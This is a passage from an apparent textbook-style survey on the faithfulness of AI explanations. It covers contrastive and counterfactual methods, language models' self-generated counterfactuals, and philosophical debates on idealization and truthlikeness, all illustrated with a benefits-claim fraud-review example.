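Altering sets show which features could change a decision, but not how strongly each one favoured the fact over the foil. Weight of evidence measures this. The statistician I. J. Good developed it from Alan Turing's wartime work on codebreaking. For a piece of evidence *e*, a fact *h* and a foil *h′*, the weight is

log [P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | *h′*)]

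P(*e* | *h*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if *h* is right. A positive weight favours the fact, a negative weight favours the foil, and a weight of zero means the evidence is equally likely under both. With base-2 logarithms, the weight is measured in bits, and each bit doubles the odds.

Suppose the benefits office replaces its scoring table with a naive Bayes classifier. This simple model stores how often each feature occurs under each decision and treats the features as independent once the decision is known. The columns for the three decisions show these frequencies, and the last two columns give each feature's weight in favour of fraud review.

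| Feature | Fraud review | Documents | Approval | Weight against documents | Weight against approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: address change | 80% | 20% | 10% | +2 bits | +3 bits |
| B: income mismatch | 80% | 40% | 5% | +1 bit | +4 bits |
| C: late form | 30% | 60% | 15% | −1 bit | +1 bit |
| D: foreign account | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The address change, for example, is four times as common in fraud reviews as in document requests, so its weight is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. For a claim with all four features, the weights against a document request add up to 2 bits. The classifier also accounts for how common each decision is. If document requests are twice as common as fraud reviews, it subtracts 1 bit, which leaves 1 bit, or odds of 2 to 1 in favour of fraud review. The weights against approval add up to 8 bits. If approvals are 16 times as common as fraud reviews, it subtracts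 4 bits, which leaves 4 bits, or odds of 16 to 1 in favour of fraud review.

The late form counts in favor of fraud review when the foil is approval, but against it when the foil is a document request. A single importance score for the form would hide this difference.

Removing a feature takes away its weight and adds the weight of its absence, because absence is evidence too. An address change is absent from 20% of fraud reviews and 80% of document requests, so its absence has a weight of log₂(0.2/0.8), or −2 bits. If the address change turns out to be an error, the balance for fraud review over a document request therefore falls by 4 bits, from +1 to −3, and the classifier requests documents instead.

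Adding up the weights is also misleading if the features aren't independent. If people who move house tend to send their forms in late, the two features carry some of the same information, and adding their weights counts it twice.

For a naive Bayes classifier, the weights describe the actual calculation. A neural network doesn't usually store the probabilities needed to compute such weights, so somebody has to estimate them, for instance from its past decisions. The resulting weights would describe a pattern in the decisions rather than what the network used to make them, so they might not be faithful.

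### Finding the contrast inside a neural network

Jacovi and colleagues computed contrastive explanations from a neural network's internal calculations. The kind of network they studied turns a text into a vector *h*, a long list of numbers. Its final layer has one row of weights for each class. The network multiplies *h* by each row to get that class's score, then chooses the class with the highest score.

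To compare a fact with a foil, the researchers subtract the foil's row of weights from the fact's row, which gives a direction *u* = *w*(fact) − *w*(foil). The network scores the fact above the foil exactly when *u*·*h* is positive. They then project *h* onto this direction:

*C*(*h*) = (*u*·*h* / *u*·*u*) *u*

The projection keeps the part of *h* that separates fact from foil. It removes the rest, which adds the same amount to both scores. For example, suppose *h* is (3, 2), the fact's row is (2, 1) and the foil's row is (0, 1). The scores are 8 and 2. The direction *u* is (2, 0), so the projection is (3, 0). The second number in *h* added 2 to both scores, so it did not affect the choice between them.

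A caseworker can't read a vector, so the researchers also remove something she would recognise and measure what happens. To remove a word, they replace it with a blank. To remove a concept, such as whether two sentences share their important words, they delete from *h* every direction in which a simple linear classifier could still detect it. They then calculate

*δ* = *p*(fact) / [*p*(fact) + *p*(foil)] − *q*(fact) / [*q*(fact) + *q*(foil)]

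where *p* is a probability before the removal and *q* is the probability after it. If the fact falls from 60% to 30% and the foil rises from 20% to 30%, *δ* is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. The other classes don't affect the result.

To check the method, the researchers trained a model on texts with artificial markers that separated particular classes. The method correctly ranked these markers as the most contrastive. They also tested negations in the second sentence of each pair, where negations are common if that sentence contradicts the first. Negations mattered more to the model's choice of "contradicts" over "follows" (0.195) than to its choice of "contradicts" over "neither" (0.051).

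The technique for removing concepts erases only the information that a linear classifier can detect, and only from the vector that enters the final layer. If the preference doesn't change, the final layer didn't use the concept, but an earlier layer may have. Someone investigating bias therefore can't conclude from a result near zero that the model didn't use a person's ethnicity.

Jacovi and colleagues published the method in 2021 for models that choose from a few classes. Today's language models also end in a layer with one row of weights for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so the same subtraction can compare "reject" with "approve". The comparison reveals less if the model writes several pages of reasoning before it answers, because that reasoning may already have determined the answer.

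### Agents that follow plans

Unlike a classifier, which makes one decision at a time, an agent carries out a sequence of actions, and its overseer may ask why it took one action rather than another. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, answers such questions for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programs that store their goals, the plans they can use and explicit beliefs about their situation. The plans form a tree in which some goals require the agent to complete all the steps below them, while others let it choose one of several options.

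In Winikoff's example, an office agent wants coffee. It can get free coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, better coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. Ann is out, and the agent starts by fetching its own staff card. A full explanation of that action has six factors:

- it wants to get kitchen coffee
- it has its own card
- a staff card is available
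- Ann is not in her office
- it prefers its own card to a colleague's
- it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee

Suppose the overseer asks why the agent fetched its own card rather than borrowing a colleague's. Winikoff uses the foil to filter the explanation. The program finds the point in the tree where the paths to the two actions separate and drops the goals and conditions that both paths share. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that the overseer would have asked about those actions if they had surprised her. The two remaining factors are that the agent has its own card and that it prefers this card to a colleague's.

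How much the filter removes depends on where the paths separate. If the overseer asks why the agent fetched its card rather than walking to the shop, the paths separate at the top of the tree, and the same rules keep all six factors. If she doesn't name a foil, the program considers every valid one, meaning any alternative the agent could have started on at a point where it had a choice. It drops a factor only if it would drop it for all of these foils, so it would keep all six here too.

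Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared the length of the full explanation of each action with that of the contrastive explanation for each valid foil. Once the full explanation had more than about 10 factors, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly constant, so the difference grew as full explanations got longer. Contrastive explanations were also substantially shorter for two example programs from a competition (a lift controller and a logistics application). However, participants in his survey preferred the full explanation in some scenarios.

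In *Modeling Contrastiveness in Argumentation* (2022), Borg and Bex also compute contrast by comparing sets of reasons. They work with systems that accept or reject arguments depending on which other arguments attack or defend them. They distinguish two readings of a contrastive question. For the first, they remove from the reasons for the fact any that also belong to the explanation of the foil. For the second, they keep only the reasons that the two explanations share. If John got a loan and Harry didn't, the first kind of answer might be that John earns over 100,000, and the second might be that John applied first and the bank had only one loan to give.

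Winikoff's explanations can be faithful because the program takes them from the same tree the agent uses to act. Agents built on language models generally have no such tree. He suggests building a model of such an agent's observed behaviour and attributing beliefs and intentions to it. That would be a surrogate model, and somebody would have to check its fidelity.

### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

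The easiest approach with a language model is to ask it what would have changed its answer. This self-explanation is unusually easy to test. An overseer can make the suggested change and give the new input to the model in a fresh conversation, and the counterfactual is valid if the output flips.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also tested whether these counterfactuals were minimal. For most inputs nobody knows the smallest change that would flip the output, so the researchers chose tasks with only a few features:

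- predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 from age and education (1,920 combinations)
- predicting whether a house costs more than $1.5 million from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 combinations)
- predicting heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 combinations)

They asked seven language models for a prediction on every combination, so for each model they could look up the nearest input with the opposite prediction. To measure distance, they divided the change in each feature by the feature's full range and averaged the results. The excess distance of a valid counterfactual is how much farther it is from the original input than the nearest input with the opposite prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

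The researchers asked for counterfactuals in two ways. In one version, the model could change the data however it liked. In the other, they asked for the smallest possible change and explained how they would measure it. These are the results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025:

| Task | Valid, free edits | Excess distance | Valid, minimal edits | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
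| Income | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.02 |

With free edits, o3 always flipped its prediction, but often by making extreme changes. When asked to change a house so that it would cost more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the data, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 46% of the time. An overseer learns very little from such an extreme example. When the researchers asked for minimal edits, most of o3's changes were too small to flip the prediction. The other models showed the same trade-off, and between 10% and 67% of their minimal edits flipped the prediction. Across all models and tasks, the models found an exact minimal counterfactual 2.9% of the time with free edits and 14.9% of the time when asked for one.

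To find the cause, Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B. 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording, so most of the failures weren't due to predictions changing between conversations. In a separate test, o3 always picked the closest of four options, so the problem wasn't simply that models couldn't calculate the distance.

The most likely remaining explanation is that the models are bad at predicting their own behaviour. The researchers read 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B and found no explicit attempt to predict its own behaviour. The traces often described the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model. When the researchers instructed the model to predict its own answers, the share of valid counterfactuals on the house task rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

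In September 2026, Kalyvas and colleagues reported better results on ordinary text. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative and on judging whether one statement followed from another. Every prompt asked for minimal edits. The share of edits that flipped the model's own answer ranged from 3% to 96.5%, and it rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. On average across prompts, 87% to 94% of the largest models' edits flipped their answers.

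This does not overturn the 2025 finding. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how closely the edited text resembled the original, not whether a smaller edit would have worked, and they say they don't claim to have found the smallest possible edits. One example in their prompts changes the description of a film from "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". This flips the label, but changing one of the criticisms might have been enough. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, asked their models for edits that only just cross the decision boundary, which is much harder than replacing negative words with positive ones. Both sets of results come from models released by April 2025, so they don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

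Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to list the words behind its answer and then change only those. The edits more closely matched the words human annotators had marked as important, but they did not flip the answer more reliably. An overseer might therefore find these explanations more convincing although they are no more faithful.

The model's suggestions are best used as starting points for software to test. The software can discard any that don't flip the output. For the rest, it can undo the changes one at a time and keep only those that the flip depends on. If a language model handled the benefits claim and suggested removing both the address change and the mismatch to get a document request, this procedure might show that removing the address change was enough. Mayne and colleagues note that researchers already generate counterfactuals for text in a similar way, using an algorithm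 that replaces keywords and tests each version on the model.

### Which overseer can use which method

The choice of method depends first on the overseer's access to the system. A benefits office that rents its system may only be able to submit inputs and see outputs.

| Method | What it needs from the system | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual search | Outputs for new inputs; the fast version also needs the model's gradients (how the output responds to small changes in the input) | A caseworker checking the facts behind one decision |
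| Logic-based sets | The complete model, small enough for a solver | A caseworker, if the list is short; an auditor who needs proof |
| Weight of evidence | The probability of each feature under each decision | A professional used to weighing evidence, such as a doctor |
| Projection | The network's weights and internal vectors | An engineer investigating a suspected shortcut |
| Filtered plan explanation | The agent's plan tree and a record of its actions | An operator or investigator asking about one action |
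| Self-generated counterfactual | Only the ability to put questions to the model | Any overseer whose software tests the answers |

For a caseworker deciding a single claim, the complete list of altering sets is the best option if the system is simple enough for a solver, because a single counterfactual may leave out the one fact she could show to be wrong. If the system is too large, several tested counterfactuals are a reasonable substitute, as long as she knows the list may be incomplete.

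None of these methods is enough for investigators or people who repair systems. Every method that starts from the claim's features would identify the income mismatch but not the faulty data feed behind it. Altering sets can show a repairer which features a decision depends on, but she would still have to test any change to the system on many other claims.

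## Whether an explanation must be true or only close to the truth

Many explanations of AI decisions are false if read literally. LIME describes a neural network as if it were a linear model, and the two-question surrogate for the benefits office treats late forms as if they never counted. Physicists and economists also work with statements they know to be false, and philosophers of science have long argued about whether such statements can explain anything. Overseers can use much of that debate, although they work under different conditions from scientists.

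### Hempel's conditions and their weaker versions

The philosopher Carl Hempel gave the classic account of scientific explanation. On his account, an explanans consists of general laws *L* and particular conditions *C*, and it has to meet two conditions:

- Inference: the explanandum *E* must follow logically from *L* and *C*.
- Truth: *L* and *C* must be true.

A "potential explanation" is an argument that meets the inference condition, whether or not its premises are true. Hempel thought it was not enough for the evidence to support the explanans, because an argument could then stop being an explanation when someone found new evidence.

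For an AI decision, *L* is the rule stated in the explanation, *C* is the features of the case and *E* is the system's decision. The inference condition holds for a claim if a surrogate's rule, applied to that claim, yields the system's decision. Fidelity is the share of claims for which this condition holds. The truth condition is closer to faithfulness. Niiniluoto (2018) notes in *Explanation by Idealized Theories* that if the laws are causal, the conditions should specify real causes. Likewise, an explanation of an AI decision should name what the system really used.

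A surrogate can meet the inference condition and still give the wrong reasons. The surrogate that scores foreign accounts instead of address changes reproduces every past decision of the benefits office. It therefore gives a potential explanation of every past fraud review, but none of these explanations is true.

Niiniluoto thinks both of Hempel's conditions are too strict for science, where even the best theories are usually false in some respect. He replaces them with weaker ones. The explanandum need only follow approximately, meaning the theory yields a statement *E′* close enough to *E*. How close it must be depends on the context and the judgement of the scientific community. The explanans need only be truthlike, or close to the whole truth about its subject. Truthlikeness belongs to a theory as a whole, so a theory can contain false statements and still be truthlike if it gets enough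 right. Philosophers have proposed several numerical measures of truthlikeness.

Niiniluoto's truthlikeness condition is stricter than Hempel's truth condition in one respect, because it excludes tautologies, which are true but carry no information. This is useful for judging official explanations. For example, "The system decided on the basis of the information in your claim" is probably true of every decision the office makes, so it doesn't help anyone understand a particular one.

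Niiniluoto also holds that if a theory would explain a broad enough body of data, the data are evidence that it is truthlike. People reason similarly when they trust a surrogate because it reproduces the system's decisions. The benefits office's past files aren't broad enough for this. Foreign accounts and address changes always occur together in them, so no one can tell from the files which of the two the system uses.

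### Which distortions are acceptable

Philosophers' favourite idealization is the ideal gas law, *pV* = *RT*, which relates a gas's pressure *p*, volume *V* and temperature *T* through a constant *R*. The law ignores the attraction between molecules (*a*) and the space they take up (*b*), so it is strictly false of every real gas. In the 1970s, the Polish philosopher Leszek Nowak proposed stating such hidden assumptions openly and then removing them one at a time:

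1. If *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, then *pV* = *RT*.
2. If *b* = 0, then *pV* = *RT* − *a*/*V*.
3. (*p* + *a*/*V*²)(*V* − *b*) = *RT*.

Niiniluoto reads the "if" statements as counterfactuals about a world like ours, except that gas molecules have no size and do not attract each other. Read this way, the statements can be true even though no such gas exists.

The same treatment works for the two-question surrogate, which gets two of the 16 possible claims wrong. If late forms scored nothing, the system would decide all 16 claims as the surrogate does. Removing that assumption adds a rule to request documents if there is no income mismatch but the address has changed and the form was late. With this rule, the surrogate matches the system on every claim. Even without this rule, a caseworker who has read the assumption knows to be careful when a form is late.

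The assumption behind a surrogate of a neural network is much harder to state this precisely. A LIME user knows that the method approximates the network as linear near the case being explained, but usually doesn't know how much this distorts the explanation.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks why scientists accept the ideal gas law when a similar simplification caused a scandal in the Netherlands. In 2021 the Dutch health institute built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the institute assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much farther. This blamed farms disproportionately, and the assumption was later dropped. The ideal gas law also contains falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't have made the Dutch model unacceptable.

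Sullivan's main candidate for the difference is a view from the philosopher Michael Strevens, which she calls minimalist idealization. It holds that a good idealization isolates the factors that made a difference and distorts only those that didn't. At low pressure and high temperature, the interactions between gas molecules barely affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related, and ignoring them makes that plain. At high pressure they do matter, so physicists use another law. The distance that road nitrogen travels also matters, because it affects who caused the pollution.

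### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin's claim that surrogate explanations "must be wrong" is part of an argument against using black boxes when the stakes are high. The argument has four steps:

1. An explanation that matched the system perfectly would be as good as the system itself, so nobody would need the system.
2. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere.
3. People should not trust an explanation of this kind in a high-stakes case.
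4. Institutions should therefore stop using black-box systems in such cases.

Proofs cited in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) support the second step. They show that finding a readable explanation that exactly reproduces a model's predictions is typically NP-hard or worse, except in very restricted cases.

But the second step applies only to explanations that imitate the system, as surrogates do. Other simple explanations must leave something out, but they can still be true. "The address change and the income mismatch were enough to send this claim to fraud review" is far simpler than the scoring table and exactly true, although it leaves out the late form.

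The third step needs more support, because an explanation that is wrong in some cases may still be reliable in others. Suppose the office requests documents for a claim with an address change and a late form. The two-question surrogate would approve the claim, so a caseworker who compares that result with the actual decision can see that the surrogate doesn't explain it. But the same check would not expose the foreign-account surrogate, which matches the actual decision but gives the wrong reason for it. Rudin's worry is most serious for explanations of that kind, because the overseer gets no warning.

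Whether the fourth step follows depends on what other models are available. If a model that people can read decides claims as well as the black box, the office should use that model and won't need a surrogate. The replies to Rudin matter mainly where no such model is available.

### Four replies

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, agrees that nobody can give a fully true explanation of an opaque model's decision. He proposes aiming for understanding instead, which he thinks can rest partly on falsehoods. A subway map, for example, shows the wrong distances and tunnel locations, but passengers find their way with it because the lines, stations and interchanges are right. Páez borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for such representations, which she calls "true enough" for a purpose. But he requires a surrogate to be as faithful as possible,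 completely open about its limits, and understandable to the people it is meant for.

Páez's position is harder to defend for single decisions than for whole models. Most philosophers think that a person can't understand why something happened if she has the cause wrong. Páez discusses Duncan Pritchard's example of a man who doesn't understand why his house burned down, because he believes that vandals did it when the cause was faulty wiring. Páez replies with an engineer who explains a bridge's collapse using Newtonian physics. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse.

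Both examples are convincing, but the difference between them matters to overseers. The engineer can identify the right cause even though his theory is slightly inaccurate, whereas the homeowner has the wrong cause. A caseworker who is wrongly told that a foreign account triggered the review is in the homeowner's position. If she reads that the address change was worth "about 2 points" when the true figure is 2.1, her position is closer to the engineer's. Páez also seems to go too far when he says that true causal explanations of machine-learning decisions are impossible in principle. A caseworker can resubmit a claim without the address change, and if the decision changes, she has learned something true about why the system decided as it did, even though she can't get the complete causal story.

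Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz present a dilemma, which Oh summarises. Explanations are supposed to be true, but people can understand deep neural networks only through simplifications, so an explainer has to give up either accuracy or comprehensibility. The dilemma is real for anyone who wants to understand a whole network, but it is less pressing for a single decision, because an explainer can simplify by leaving things out rather than by distorting them. A bad choice of what to leave out can still mislead an overseer as badly as a false statement.

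Oh's answer is "bounded factivity", meaning that an explanation should be true within openly stated limits. Users should know where the explanation departs from the model, and they should test the predictions it leads to. His main example is a study by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue. The explanations suggested, among other things, that the distance between fat cells and the islets (clusters of hormone-producing cells) was important. The researchers then measured this distance and tested its link to diabetes with statistical models that accounted for age, sex and body mass index.

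Oh limits his defence to supervised learning in science, assumes that researchers have access to the model, and leaves out proprietary systems and generative models. He also admits that he has no measurable criterion for when the bounds are tight enough. A caseworker could therefore accept bounded factivity and still not know whether to rely on a particular explanation.

Will Fleisher gives the most direct defence of LIME and similar methods. As Sullivan reports it, he argues that they idealize a black box much as scientists idealize nature, by simplifying, highlighting the features that made a difference, and focusing on one causal pattern among many. Sullivan replies that having the same purpose as a good idealization isn't enough, because LIME could be designed to pick out the features that mattered and still pick the wrong ones. She therefore proposes a way to test whether an explanation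 method succeeds.

### Sullivan's framework

SIDEs is short for "separating idealization from deceptive explanations". The framework has four phases, each with its own questions.

| Phase | What the evaluator asks | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the explanation for, and is that right for this setting? | A tool built to create trust wins it without informing anyone |
| Idealization practice | How does the method distort the system, and what justifies this? | Developers call a distortion an idealization but give no justification |
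| Ideals and rules | What must the explanation preserve, and what test would show that it does? | The explanation drops a feature that the decision depended on |
| User-facing explanation | Do users understand what the explanation is for and where it stops? | A claimant mistakes advice on what to change for the reason she was refused |

An explanation method succeeds if it meets the standard in every phase and the phases fit together. A method can pass all the technical tests and still fail because it answers a question the user didn't have.

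The third phase needs precise tests. Sullivan takes minimalist idealization as her working assumption and formulates three possible rules. In her notation, *b* is the black box and *e* is the explanation model:

- Map: *b*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) for every input *x*. The explanation model gives the same output as the black box everywhere.
- Elimination: *b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*), where *X* is all the features of a case and *Y* is any set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing them must leave the decision unchanged.
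- Prob: *P*(rule(*x*)) > *t*. One of the other rules holds with a probability above some threshold *t*.

The two surrogates for the benefits office show how much the choice of test matters. Suppose the past files contain all eight types of claim in which the foreign account and the address change are either both present or both absent. The last column shows the result of applying elimination to the claim with all four features.

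| Surrogate | Matches on types in past files | Matches on all possible claims | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, then address change | 7 of 8 | 14 of 16 | Passes |
| Foreign account scored in place of address change | 8 of 8 | 10 of 16 | Fails |

The surrogate with the wrong reasons has better fidelity on the past files, but it fails elimination. It treats the address change as irrelevant, yet removing the address change leads to a document request instead of fraud review. The two-question surrogate uses only the address change and the mismatch. It passes elimination because the claim stays in fraud review when the late form, the foreign account or both are removed.

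Map is a demanding test if it covers every input, but in practice developers test a sample, which can have the same blind spot as the office's files. Elimination tests the stated reasons directly and works for one decision at a time, but somebody has to run it for each decision. An explanation that lists every feature also passes elimination automatically, because it treats nothing as irrelevant. Strevens's own test prevents this by requiring the smallest set of features that still entails the result. Sullivan suggests that a good idealization may have to satisfy both map and elimination.

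Prob makes either rule easier to meet, but whether a high probability is enough depends on who needs the explanation. A developer looking for bugs can work with reasons that are usually right. Someone who asks about a single decision may want the actual reason rather than the most probable one.

LIME and SHAP do poorly by these rules. Neither meets the map rule, and in one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method came close to 85% agreement with the black box, while LIME often scored lower. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly. But other researchers had built classifiers for which LIME and SHAP explanations hid the most important feature, which suggests that these methods don't reliably satisfy elimination. The guaranteeing sets that logic-based methods compute for small models do satisfy it.

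Sullivan argues that counterfactual explanations involve idealization too, because somebody has to pick a few counterfactuals out of many, and this choice presents some differences as the ones that matter. She is answering supporters of these explanations, who say that the explanations can't be false, since the counterfactuals come from the black box itself.

The risk is greatest when the counterfactual is meant to help the person affected get a better result, which researchers call recourse. Useful advice mentions only things the person can change, so a recourse explanation can't include her sex or ethnicity, even if that made the biggest difference to the decision. The advice may be correct, but it is misleading as an account of the decision. Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien have therefore suggested calling it a recommendation. If a benefits office showed its caseworkers the output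 of software designed to advise claimants, a caseworker looking for discrimination would find none, however much there was. Even as advice, recourse explanations can be unrealistic, because most methods ignore how one change in a person's life affects another.

Sullivan concludes that idealization failure is widespread among these methods. This is a qualitative judgement, not a measured failure rate, and it assumes that the methods are meant to be minimalist idealizations. A method that fails by that standard could succeed by another. Chemists, for instance, use two incompatible models of the chemical bond because each captures something the other misses, and an auditor could similarly combine LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals. But nobody has settled how to weigh them when they disagree, and several explanations at once can confuse people, so Sullivan doubts that this would help outside technical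 audits. She also warns developers against declaring that their method belongs to a new kind of idealization without first justifying that kind.

### Giving up the claim to truth

A different response is to stop claiming that explanations reveal the system's real reasons. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, base their standard on van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. On this view, a scientific theory needs to be empirically adequate, meaning that it fits everything people can observe, but it doesn't have to be true about what lies behind the observations.

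For AI, this means a surrogate must agree with the black box on every available observation. A single mismatch makes the surrogate inadequate until someone corrects it. Developers must also commit to a procedure for correcting it and document their assumptions and choices so that outsiders can check them. Overseers and auditors get explanations by querying this record. Müller and colleagues built such a record for a neural network that classifies tabular data, with an algorithm that revises a set of readable rules as new observations arrive.

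Empirical adequacy is stricter than ordinary surrogate modelling, which tolerates some disagreement with the black box. It is also more limited, because it covers only inputs that someone has tried. Different explanation methods often give incompatible accounts of the same model, so a shared, maintained record would especially help investigators by giving everyone the same starting point. The framework assumes that the black box doesn't change, so an office would have to deal with retraining separately.

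For a caseworker who has to act on the reasons, however, empirical adequacy is not enough. The foreign-account surrogate agrees with every past decision in the benefits office, so it is empirically adequate until it fails to match a new one, perhaps on a claim from someone who has moved but has no account abroad. By then, it has already given caseworkers the wrong reason for every earlier fraud review. If two surrogates fit all the observations, this standard lets developers choose the more useful one, for instance the more compact.

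The problem is smaller for AI systems than for nature, though, because an office can often submit invented claims to its system, while physicists can't arrange every observation they would like. One claim with an address change, an income mismatch and no foreign account would be enough to rule out the misleading surrogate. An office that deliberately collects such observations gets much closer to faithfulness than one that waits for them to turn up. If the system uses only a handful of yes-or-no features, the office can try every combination, which is impossible with free text or images.

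### A true explanation of the model is not a truth about the world

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the system. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that scientists often forget this. They distinguish the real phenomenon *f*, a model *h*\* that predicts it, and an explanation *g*\* of the model. Reliability means the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness means the explanation matches the model. Neither shows that the model reaches its predictions the way nature produces the outcome.

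One case involves networks trained to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on test images from the same sources as their training images, but lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Faithful explanations showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of an image. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis because the positive and negative images had come from different sources.

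More testing doesn't always reveal such a problem. If a misleading feature goes along with the disease in every population that researchers can test, a network that uses it will pass every test. Oh and Jin then consider the extreme case of two models that both predict perfectly, though only one works as the phenomenon does. Reliability and faithfulness can be perfect for both, so only outside evidence, such as an experiment or an independent theory, can show which model has the right structure.

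Faithful explanations can still help overseers. The explanations of the X-ray networks highlighted the side labels without marking them as irrelevant to the disease, but anyone who knew how radiologists read an image could recognize this. An unfaithful explanation that highlighted only the lungs would have hidden the networks' reliance on the labels.

### From scientists to overseers

Scientists can use false models because they know a great deal about them. Sullivan points out that the ideal gas law works as an idealization mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it is inaccurate. Many people who receive explanations of AI decisions don't know in detail how machine learning works, so a warning that "this is a simplification" is too vague for them to act on. The caseworker, for example, needs to know that the surrogate may be wrong when a form is late.

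An investigator's position is closest to the scientist's. She can treat an explanation as a hypothesis, as the diabetes researchers did, and test it before she accuses anyone or changes anything. A partly false explanation can still point her to the right place, and if it misleads her, she mainly loses time. A repairer can work similarly, as long as she tests the change on other claims before using it.

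Someone who has to approve or override a single claim has much less room for error. Scientists usually want to explain a general pattern, and a model that captures the pattern can be wrong about individual cases. Sullivan observes that many explanation methods do the reverse and distort the system's general behaviour to describe one case. She wonders whether this is a new kind of idealization, perhaps one of "hasty generalization", that still needs to be justified. Overseers may not have time to compensate for these errors by checking claims themselves. Páez noted that a large survey of explanation methods contained no experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation.

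Niiniluoto's weaker inference condition is also of little use for a single categorical decision. A surrogate that predicts a score of 5.8 when the system gives 6 is approximately right, but one that predicts a document request when the system opened a fraud review is wrong, and no scientific convention about acceptable distance will help the claimant. An explanation of such a decision should therefore yield exactly that decision. Any feature it names should be one the system used, and any change it recommends should have the stated effect. The explanation can leave out a lot, as long as the overseer knows that it does.

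Another problem is that the explainer may have a stake in the result. The company that sells the benefits system may also choose the explanation method, the test data and the level of agreement that counts as good enough. Niiniluoto leaves the choice of that level to the scientific community, whose members can criticise one another, but a caseworker usually has no such community to rely on. If the company's explanations never mention late forms, it can truthfully say that every explanation simplifies, but this simplification may hide the part of the rule that harms seriously ill claimants. To find out, someone outside the company has to be able to submit claims that differ only in whether the form was late.

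## How closeness to the truth can be measured

A caseworker who has to choose between two imperfect explanations needs to know which is closer to the truth. Philosophers have been trying to define this closeness precisely since the 1960s. The first attempt failed completely. Later measures give usable results on small examples such as the benefits claim, but they all depend on choices that can't be derived from logic.

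### Close to being true, or close to the whole truth

The solar system has eight planets. The statement that it has nine is false, but much closer to the truth than the statement that it has nine billion. The statement that it has zero or more planets is true, but someone who wants to know the number would learn more from "nine". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) uses examples like these to distinguish approximate truth from truthlikeness. Approximate truth is closeness to being true, so all true statements have it equally, however uninformative they are. Truthlikeness, which Niiniluoto requires of an explanans, is closeness to the whole truth. It also depends on how informative a statement is, so a false statement can be more truthlike than a true one.

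The difference matters for AI explanations because the safest way to avoid error is to say very little. Take the benefits claim that scored 6 points and went to fraud review. A feature counts as having mattered here if changing it alone would have changed the outcome. The whole truth then has four verdicts: the address change (A) and the income mismatch (B) mattered, and the late form (C) and the foreign account (D) did not.

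Now compare two explanations:

- "B mattered." This is true, but it gives only one of the four verdicts.
- "A, B and C mattered, and D did not." This gives all four verdicts, and one is wrong.

The two have the same approximate truth only if the error about the late form is given no weight. It is harder to say which is more truthlike, because one is incomplete and the other contains an error.

The "whole truth" depends on the question being asked. If the caseworker asks why the office didn't approve the claim, the late form belongs in the answer. Measuring how close an answer comes to the whole truth therefore requires specifying the question first.

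### Popper's definition and why it failed

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed the first definition in 1963. He compared theories by their logical consequences, meaning everything that follows from them. Cevolani and Festa (2018), in *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*, write Cn_T(*h*) for the true consequences of a theory *h* and Cn_F(*h*) for its false ones. On Popper's definition, *h* is at least as close to the truth as *g* if

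Cn_T(*h*) ⊇ Cn_T(*g*) and Cn_F(*h*) ⊆ Cn_F(*g*)

In words, *h* has every true consequence that *g* has, and no false consequence that *g* lacks. It is closer to the truth than *g* if it also has an extra true consequence or lacks one of *g*'s false ones.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller (not the Miller who defined contrastive questions) independently proved that this definition never ranks one false theory above another. *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails* (Oddie and Cevolani, 2022) gives a short proof. Suppose *h* and *g* are both false, and let *f* be a false consequence of *h*.

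- If *h* has a true consequence *a* that *g* lacks, then "*a* and *f*" is a false consequence of *h*. It can't follow from *g*, because then *a* would follow from *g* too. So *h* has gained a falsehood along with the truth.
- If *h* avoids a false consequence *q* that *g* has, consider "if *f*, then *q*". Logicians count such a statement as true whenever its first part is false, so this one is true. It follows from *g*, because *q* does. It can't follow from *h*, because *h* already implies *f* and would then imply *q* as well. So *h* has lost a truth along with the falsehood.

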